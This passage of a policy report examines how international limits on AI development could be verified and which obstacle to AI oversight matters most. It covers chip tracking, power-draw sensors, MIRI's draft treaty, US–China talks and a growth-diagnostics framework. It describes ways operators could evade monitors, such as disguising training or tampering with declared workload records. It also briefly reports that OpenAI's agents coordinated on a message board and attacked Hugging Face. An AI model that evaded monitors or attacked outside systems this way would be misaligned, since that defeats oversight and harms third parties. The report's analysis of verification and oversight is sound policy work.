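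An agreement helps only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Large data centres, advanced chips and heavy power use are fairly easy to see, but research ideas are not, since a better training method may fit on a few pages. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a computation is for, because the same chip can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or run agents that design the next model.

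| Method | What it detects | Readiness | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a monitored site | Feasible for new chips; older ones need tracing | How much computing power a country has, and where |
| Export controls | Little; they restrict supply | In use since 2022 | Almost nothing |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use | Location and rough size |
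| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips, and chips that should be switched off | Familiar from arms control | Layout and security, and perhaps code or weights |
| Sensors on or near chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Laboratory tests | The pattern of work, and more if inspectors rerun it |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including research | Could start soon | Whatever the source knows |

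### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest part of the problem because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A registry could track each chip from the factory to the data centre. If a factory refused to take part, other countries could cut off its supply of equipment.

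Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings that house them for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. In principle, that is enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still recommends tracking the chips themselves, because rogue data centres are so hard to find.

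Export controls limit how many chips a rival can buy, but don't show what it does with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the American controls provide no way to check how a buyer uses a chip, spot resale through a third country, or stop a restricted company from renting the same computing power online. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tried to close some of these gaps with a rule that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

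The controls preserve the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which no registry would cover unless China agreed, and to suspect that any proposed limit is another way of holding it back.

### Finding data centres and looking inside

Researchers often measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and none of the smaller ones.

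A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they think nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

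Once inspectors know where a site is, they can count its chips, install cameras and, as a last resort, check that the power is off. Switching chips off is the most dependable safeguard because nobody has to understand what the chips were doing. It also stops all the legitimate work on them, so governments are unlikely to accept it for long. Letting foreign inspectors into the building also increases the risk that someone will steal a model.

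### Is a chip training a model or serving one?

Sensors could detect hidden training while letting permitted work continue. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or serving a model, then flagged any other pattern. It caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in a day-long test, typically within three seconds.

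The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate the long-run rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together, as they would in a large training run. The experiment also used a tiny model by current standards. And the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

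Measuring a whole building's power use is less intrusive. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to disguise. The most effective disguise often worked for a few minutes but rarely for a whole day, and in small trials it required roughly two to four times as much computation. Estimating how much computation took place is much harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same researchers, found that power readings alone constrain estimates of the amount only weakly.

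Chips could also keep their own tamper-resistant records. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. On-chip meters that count operations might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common.

Even a perfect test for whether chips are training a model would miss much of recursive self-improvement. When thousands of agents write code for the next model, the chips are running an existing model, which from outside would look much like serving many customers. To verify a waiting period, a foreign inspector would have to know what the model was working on, which means reading the research records that Anthropic would not let METR publish. Rivals could therefore check a cap on the size of training runs much more easily than a limit on AI research automation.

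### Whistleblowers

People can reveal things that sensors can't detect, such as a project's purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

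Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is over 99% with 500 staff, but 18% with 20. AI that takes over research reduces the number of people a secret project needs, so whistleblowing becomes a less reliable way to detect violations as automation advances. A government can also pick staff for their loyalty and punish anyone who talks, whereas an honest country with a free press will tend to expose its own violations.

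### A threshold that shrinks every year

A treaty could limit the number of operations used in a training run. Some laws already use this number to decide which developers they cover. But as algorithms improve, it takes fewer operations to train a model with the same ability. The table shows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model two years from now if it takes 10²⁶ today. It also shows how many H100s could do that later training in 29 days, if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

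| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |
| Ninefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

If the computing power needed for a project fell to a third each year, a project that satellites could easily find would become barely detectable within two years. If it fell to a sixth each year, the project would be well below what satellites can detect by then. A patient violator could also use a twelfth as many chips and take a year instead of a month.

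The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or roughly a fivefold to a twofold improvement each year. Progress is also uneven. They attributed a 7.2-fold gain to the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, so one discovery could use up about two years of a treaty's safety margin.

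The ninefold row shows what would happen if AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that two years of threefold gains arrived in one. Recursive self-improvement would therefore weaken the limit meant to contain it. Negotiators could lower the threshold every year to compensate, but each cut would require inspecting more sites, including smaller ones.

#### Models that anyone can download

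An open-weight model lets a violator skip the most expensive stage of training. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The seven-month gap that Finke uses comes from a 2026 estimate that compares countries. It is relevant here because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Both estimates may be out of date because Anthropic's models have since improved faster, and both leave out unreleased models.

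If the lag is three months, a 90-day waiting period would end at about the time an equally capable model became free to download. If it is seven months, the wait would end well before that. In either case, data centre inspectors cannot recall a model that is already public. Governments would have to agree to ban the publication of models above a certain capability level, and open-weight developers would lose much of their business.

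### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China and stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. It has four main parts:

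- The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor those above 10²².
- Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.
- Countries would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.
- Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

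The 16-chip cap fits the thresholds well because, at the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which addresses the shortcut of starting from open weights.

These limits are very strict. The draft would have forbidden the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans at 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit should err on the low side because nobody knows where the danger begins. But a lower limit is harder to enforce, since about 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month, and a site of that size is hard to tell from an ordinary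 building.

Scher and colleagues discuss many of the objections themselves. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think it necessary because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the compute limits. They expect enforcement to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. That argument is weaker if AI can do it, because a government could interview every known expert and still miss a few hundred AI agents running on hidden chips. They also hope to start before such AI exists, because controlling its use would require more invasive inspections than controlling training. It may already be too late for that, given how much of its research Anthropic has automated.

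Another objection is that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer, which would be worse. The reply works only if the race is likely to produce superintelligence that somebody can control. For people who think superintelligence is far off, the new surveillance powers are the more immediate danger.

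Reliable verification would largely answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, because a pause would then bind them too. A long halt would still delay the benefits of AI, which he also raises.

Countries will also want to know how the agreement ends. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they had rules for a country that wanted to leave, but none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

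Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is willing to sign such an agreement now, and suggest building up to it in stages. The draft is convincing about what a strict halt would take, but much less so about whether inspectors could keep finding every small cluster for decades.

### Does nuclear arms control show the way?

The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but they agreed to limit their missiles and let each other's inspectors count them. Most countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few large facilities that are difficult to hide. Verification does not have to be perfect. Ansari recommends the IAEA's standard, under which equipment should show clear signs of any tampering, even if it cannot prevent it. Signs such as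 a broken seal give governments time to respond.

Fear of nuclear war also made intrusive inspections acceptable. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. If governments saw AI as a comparable danger, they might accept inspections that seem unthinkable today.

AI limits differ from nuclear limits in what inspectors have to count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, and that amount does not shrink each year, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold. Unlike a warhead, an AI model has many uses and can be copied over the internet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power has far more civilian uses than nuclear material. A chip can also switch from permitted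 to forbidden work in seconds.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to small-scale AI research, because ordinary laboratories can make them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. Arms control is therefore a fairly good model for limiting the largest training runs over the next few years, but a poor one for limiting research done by AI.

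### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When their officials met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

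In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House announcement left open when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover and what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

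People in the industry have pressed for more. Employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Chinese officials who already see limits as a trap may find that combination hard to accept.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up the channel and expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The new American chip rule followed within a week, and three days later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*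 (2026). The two leaders promised closer cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government has announced a limit on training or offered to let the other inspect a data centre.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks. The talks may also build some of the trust that inspections would require.

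The channel depends on domestic rules. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. In July, OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the US government would have had no warning to send during that week.

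## How can one tell which obstacle matters most?

No government or developer can remove every obstacle at once, so it helps to know which to tackle first, and the one that looks worst may be the wrong choice. For example, the incident channel between Washington and Beijing will be of little use unless companies notice incidents quickly and report them to their own governments.

Development economists face a similar question when a poor country has bad roads, few skilled workers, high taxes and weak courts. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues that the government should look for the binding constraint, the one whose easing would raise growth most, rather than work through a long list of reforms. The binding constraint may not be the largest distortion in the economy. For example, a country might gain almost nothing from scrapping a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing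 if businesses see nothing worth investing in. Similarly, a method for proving new models safe would fill an enormous gap in knowledge but change little if developers were willing to use models without a proof.

### Signs of a binding obstacle

The most direct sign that an obstacle matters most is that easing it changes the outcome a great deal. Economists also look at prices, because whatever is holding an economy back most should be scarce and therefore expensive. Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses this method in its field projects, calls such an obstacle a "binding constraint". People spend heavily to get round it, as factories do when they buy generators because the public electricity supply keeps failing. The businesses that depend least on the scarce thing also tend to do best, so a country with unreliable electricity may have thriving tailors but no aluminium smelters. Hausmann, Klinger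 and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, call their guide a "mindbook" because it offers ways to think about a country's problems, not step-by-step instructions.

Applying these signs to AI oversight requires an outcome that can be measured without waiting for catastrophes. A company could measure how many deliberately planted flaws its reviewers catch, how many days pass between the first sign of trouble and a halt, and how often an evaluator's finding changes a decision.

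| Possible binding obstacle | What would happen if it eased | What people would pay for to get round it | Who would do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not understand the work | Reviewers with twice the time would catch far more planted flaws | AI tools that read and explain AI-written work | Teams whose mistakes show up quickly |
| Nobody can order a halt | Halts would follow alerts much sooner | Contracts or insurance that give an outsider a veto | Developers whose board or regulator can stop a project |
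| Competition punishes delay | Developers would wait longer once rivals had to wait too | Lobbying for common rules | Developers with a long lead |
| Countries cannot check on one another | Governments would accept stricter limits | Satellites, sensors and spies | Countries that already inspect each other's facilities |

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about the effect of easing an obstacle, and it suggests that the obstacle that mattered most may have changed within a few weeks. In June, a better detector would have changed little, because OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board and let the test continue. Someone with the authority and inclination to stop the test might have changed a lot. By July, however, better monitoring would have given warning of the breach, by OpenAI's own estimate.

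Spending seems to point to a shortage of human attention. The software company that He and colleagues studied now has AI review most of its changes, and METR needed a great deal of AI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But a developer pays to remove whatever slows its products, which may not be what weakens control. Most of the people whom a failure would harm have no way to buy better oversight. Field (2026) says in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that research on verifying AI treaties gets too little money, but this may show only that nobody with money wants the results yet. Similarly, McCulloch and Zileviciute (2016) caution in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* that high electricity prices do not necessarily show that electricity is what limits a country's economic growth.

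Comparing developers is harder still, because only a handful are at the frontier and they differ in many ways. Anthropic delayed its next model when it seemed to be ahead, as one would expect if competition were the main obstacle, but its founders' unusual degree of control over the company might also explain the delay. Comparing teams inside one company would be cleaner, since they share the same rivals, laws and senior managers. If the teams that get quick feedback on their mistakes caught far more planted flaws than the others, competition between companies could hardly explain the difference.

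Even in economics, the method often fails to give a clear answer. Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that it seldom identifies priorities, because almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context. After more than a decade of such studies, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that a shortage of finance is especially hard to rule out. Competition is similarly hard to rule out in AI. A developer can blame its rivals for almost any failure to slow down, and outsiders can rarely show that it would have done the same without them.

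### When every part has to work

Suppose a developer is about to adopt a dangerous change to its training recipe. There is a 0.3 chance that reviewers recognise the danger. If they do, there is a 0.6 chance that managers stop the change in time, and then a 0.8 chance that the stop holds and nobody carries on elsewhere. All three things have to happen, so the chance of keeping control is

P = 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144

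or about one in seven. Raising any one of the chances, pᵢ, by 0.1 adds 0.1 × P/pᵢ to the total. The gain is therefore largest where pᵢ is smallest. The middle column of the table shows the results, and the last column shows what happens if any one of three independent safeguards would be enough by itself.

| Improvement | Total if all three must work | Total if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | 0.944 |
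| 0.3 rises to 0.4 | 0.192 | 0.952 |
| 0.6 rises to 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.958 |
| 0.8 rises to 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.972 |

When all three parts must work, raising the weakest by 0.1 adds 0.048 to the total, while raising the strongest by 0.1 adds only 0.018. Making reviewers perfect would raise the total to 0.48, more than perfecting either of the other parts would. Recognising the danger is therefore the binding obstacle in this example. But if raising the weakest part from 0.3 costs more than about 2.7 times as much as raising the strongest from 0.8 by the same amount, the money is better spent on the strongest.

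### When safeguards replace or weaken one another

If any one safeguard is enough, the order reverses and the strongest becomes the best one to improve. Raising a safeguard's success rate from 80% to 90% cuts its failure rate from 20% to 10%, which also halves the failure rate of the whole system.

Real oversight combines the two patterns. Suppose the developer adds an AI monitor that recognises half of all dangerous changes, independently of the human reviewers. The chance that either the monitor or the reviewers notice a dangerous change is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the total rises to 0.312. Human review, previously the most valuable thing to improve, is now the least valuable: raising its chance of success by 0.1 would add only 0.024 to the total, while the same increase in the managers' chance of acting would add 0.052.

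That depends on the monitor and the reviewers missing different things. If the monitor catches everything the reviewers catch and more, the chance of noticing is just 0.5. Noticing is then the weakest part again, but extra reading time helps only if reviewers use it to find flaws that the monitor misses. Two people could agree on how reliable every safeguard is and still disagree about what to fix if only one of them expects the safeguards to fail together.

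The obstacles can also affect each other. Hausmann and colleagues write the effect of a distortion on a country's welfare as

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

where u is the average person's welfare and τⱼ is the size of distortion j. The direct cost of that distortion is λⱼ. The sum covers its side effects, which work by changing the gap between what each activity is worth to society, μᵢˢ, and what it is worth to the people doing it, μᵢᵖ. Side effects can cancel the benefit of a reform. If a country protects its carmakers with a tariff and then cuts the tariff on steel, making cars becomes more profitable, and the country may pour even more resources into an industry that was already too large.

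Better monitoring could have a similarly harmful side effect. Suppose it raises the chance of recognising a dangerous change from 0.3 to 0.4, but makes managers so confident that their chance of stopping the change falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The overall chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.144, the same as before. Side effects can also help. A common waiting period might make managers more willing to stop, raising 0.6 to 0.7, and give reviewers more time, raising 0.3 to 0.35. The overall chance would then be 0.196, slightly higher than the 0.192 from raising only the chance of recognition to 0.4.

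The speed of progress is probably the strongest link between the obstacles. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the danger as progress too fast for regulation and safety checks to keep up. It cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggesting that progress could become two to 20 times as fast. Reviewers would then have less time for each change, laws would go out of date sooner, and a developer would lose more from each week of delay.

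Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to rank constraints by their direct effects, because side effects are mostly impossible to work out in advance and are less likely to cancel a large direct gain. This shortcut is sensible for an economy with decades of statistics but riskier for AI oversight, where nobody has measured the direct effects either and much of the disagreement is about the side effects.

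### What different people would fix first

Few writers on AI rank the obstacles explicitly, but their proposals show which ones they assume matter most. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, recommends growth diagnostics partly for this reason, since anyone who favours a particular reform must have a particular model of the economy in mind.

Some people put the unsolved technical problem first. Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Without that knowledge, even a perfect regulator could only forbid building it. In the multiplication above, a chance of zero at any one step makes the total zero. Scher and colleagues nevertheless propose a treaty as the immediate remedy, because they think governments could agree to stop sooner than researchers could solve the problem. A ranking of obstacles by danger can therefore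 differ from a ranking by what to do next. Not all specialists share their view of the danger. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewer had expected.

Others put competition first. In a July 2026 open letter, employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Field counts 1,224 signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi lists Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta among them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked such tools. The request makes most sense if developers would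 slow down once they could trust their rivals to do the same, as in the race models. It is weaker evidence that competition is the only thing stopping them, because signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee or a company than delaying a model.

A third group would start with what governments can see and do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, answered the letter with 23 recommendations, including that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits and that national AI institutes develop technical skill in verification together. Field wants Congress to question AI executives under oath and CAISI to run its own tests of how long a task AI can complete, so that officials do not have to rely on press releases to learn about new abilities. These measures depend on officials acting on better information, and the OpenAI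 staff who handled the June alert did not act on the information they had.

Dean Ball also puts independent checking first, but doubts that government should do it. He writes in Hyperdimensional that possible outcomes range from noticeably better models every month or two to superintelligence, which could arrive in anywhere from a few months to two years. Verification would be useful across that range. Early drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed the requirement. Ball thinks this was probably right, because the drafts did not settle who would do the audits or who would check the auditors. He suggests that an insurer could require verification before covering a developer, without waiting for a new law.

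#### People who expect slower progress

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the newsletter Technologik, argues that society has time to improve its institutions. Even when AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit how fast the whole process runs, as in Amdahl's law. Developers must also earn back the cost of training by selling their models, and customers need time to adopt them. Automation should speed up safety research too, because many engineering advances make a model both more useful and easier to control.

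By the same law, though, the last 5% would still allow a speedup of up to 20 times. Slow adoption by customers is also a better argument against sudden economic transformation than against a loss of control inside a company.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the self-improvement loop will sustain itself. Like Naam, he argues that progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers is not evidence of progress on the rest of research. He cites an experiment, limited to two case studies, in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, partly because they persisted with approaches that were plainly not working. The results are consistent with other evidence that the feedback is still weak, but METR's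 findings suggest that AI can speed up a company's research substantially while people still choose the direction.

Slower progress would change the ranking of the obstacles as well as their urgency. With ten years to prepare, governments could train inspectors and pass laws, and researchers might learn to explain how models work. But rivalry between companies or countries could be as strong as it was at the start.

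### What 25 AI researchers said

Field and his colleagues tested some of these views by interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Nine were academics, seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, and five came from nonprofits and elsewhere in industry. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, what companies would do with models that could do it, how serious the risks were, and what might reduce them.

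Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other dangers worse, and 17 worried that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could respond. Only three raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety as a risk in itself. This low count is weak evidence against ranking competition as the most important obstacle, because Field did not ask anyone to rank the obstacles, and several interviewees brought up competitive pressure when discussing what companies would do.

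The interviewees disagreed more about whether self-improvement would become a runaway process. Sixteen expressed some doubt that it would, although only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees attributed this split partly to what people inside the companies had seen, but also to who chooses to work there and to the companies' interest in impressing investors.

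The researchers were also divided over red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. As Field explains, a precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits a vague danger less well. For example, a government could ban any model above a certain test score, but a model below it could still be good enough to take over research. Some interviewees thought that enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. Others worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would achieve nothing.

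Field reports that everyone interviewed agreed that the priorities were to let the government and the public see more of what companies are doing and to improve the government's ability to forecast and respond. Nearly all of them favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. The sample was not random and one person developed the categories for sorting the answers, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The interviews also predate the acceleration that METR measured and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Several of the researchers who preferred transparency did so because they expected any fixed rule to look foolish as the technology changed. That is a reason to avoid detailed thresholds, but someone would still have to decide when the information a company disclosed was bad enough to stop its work.
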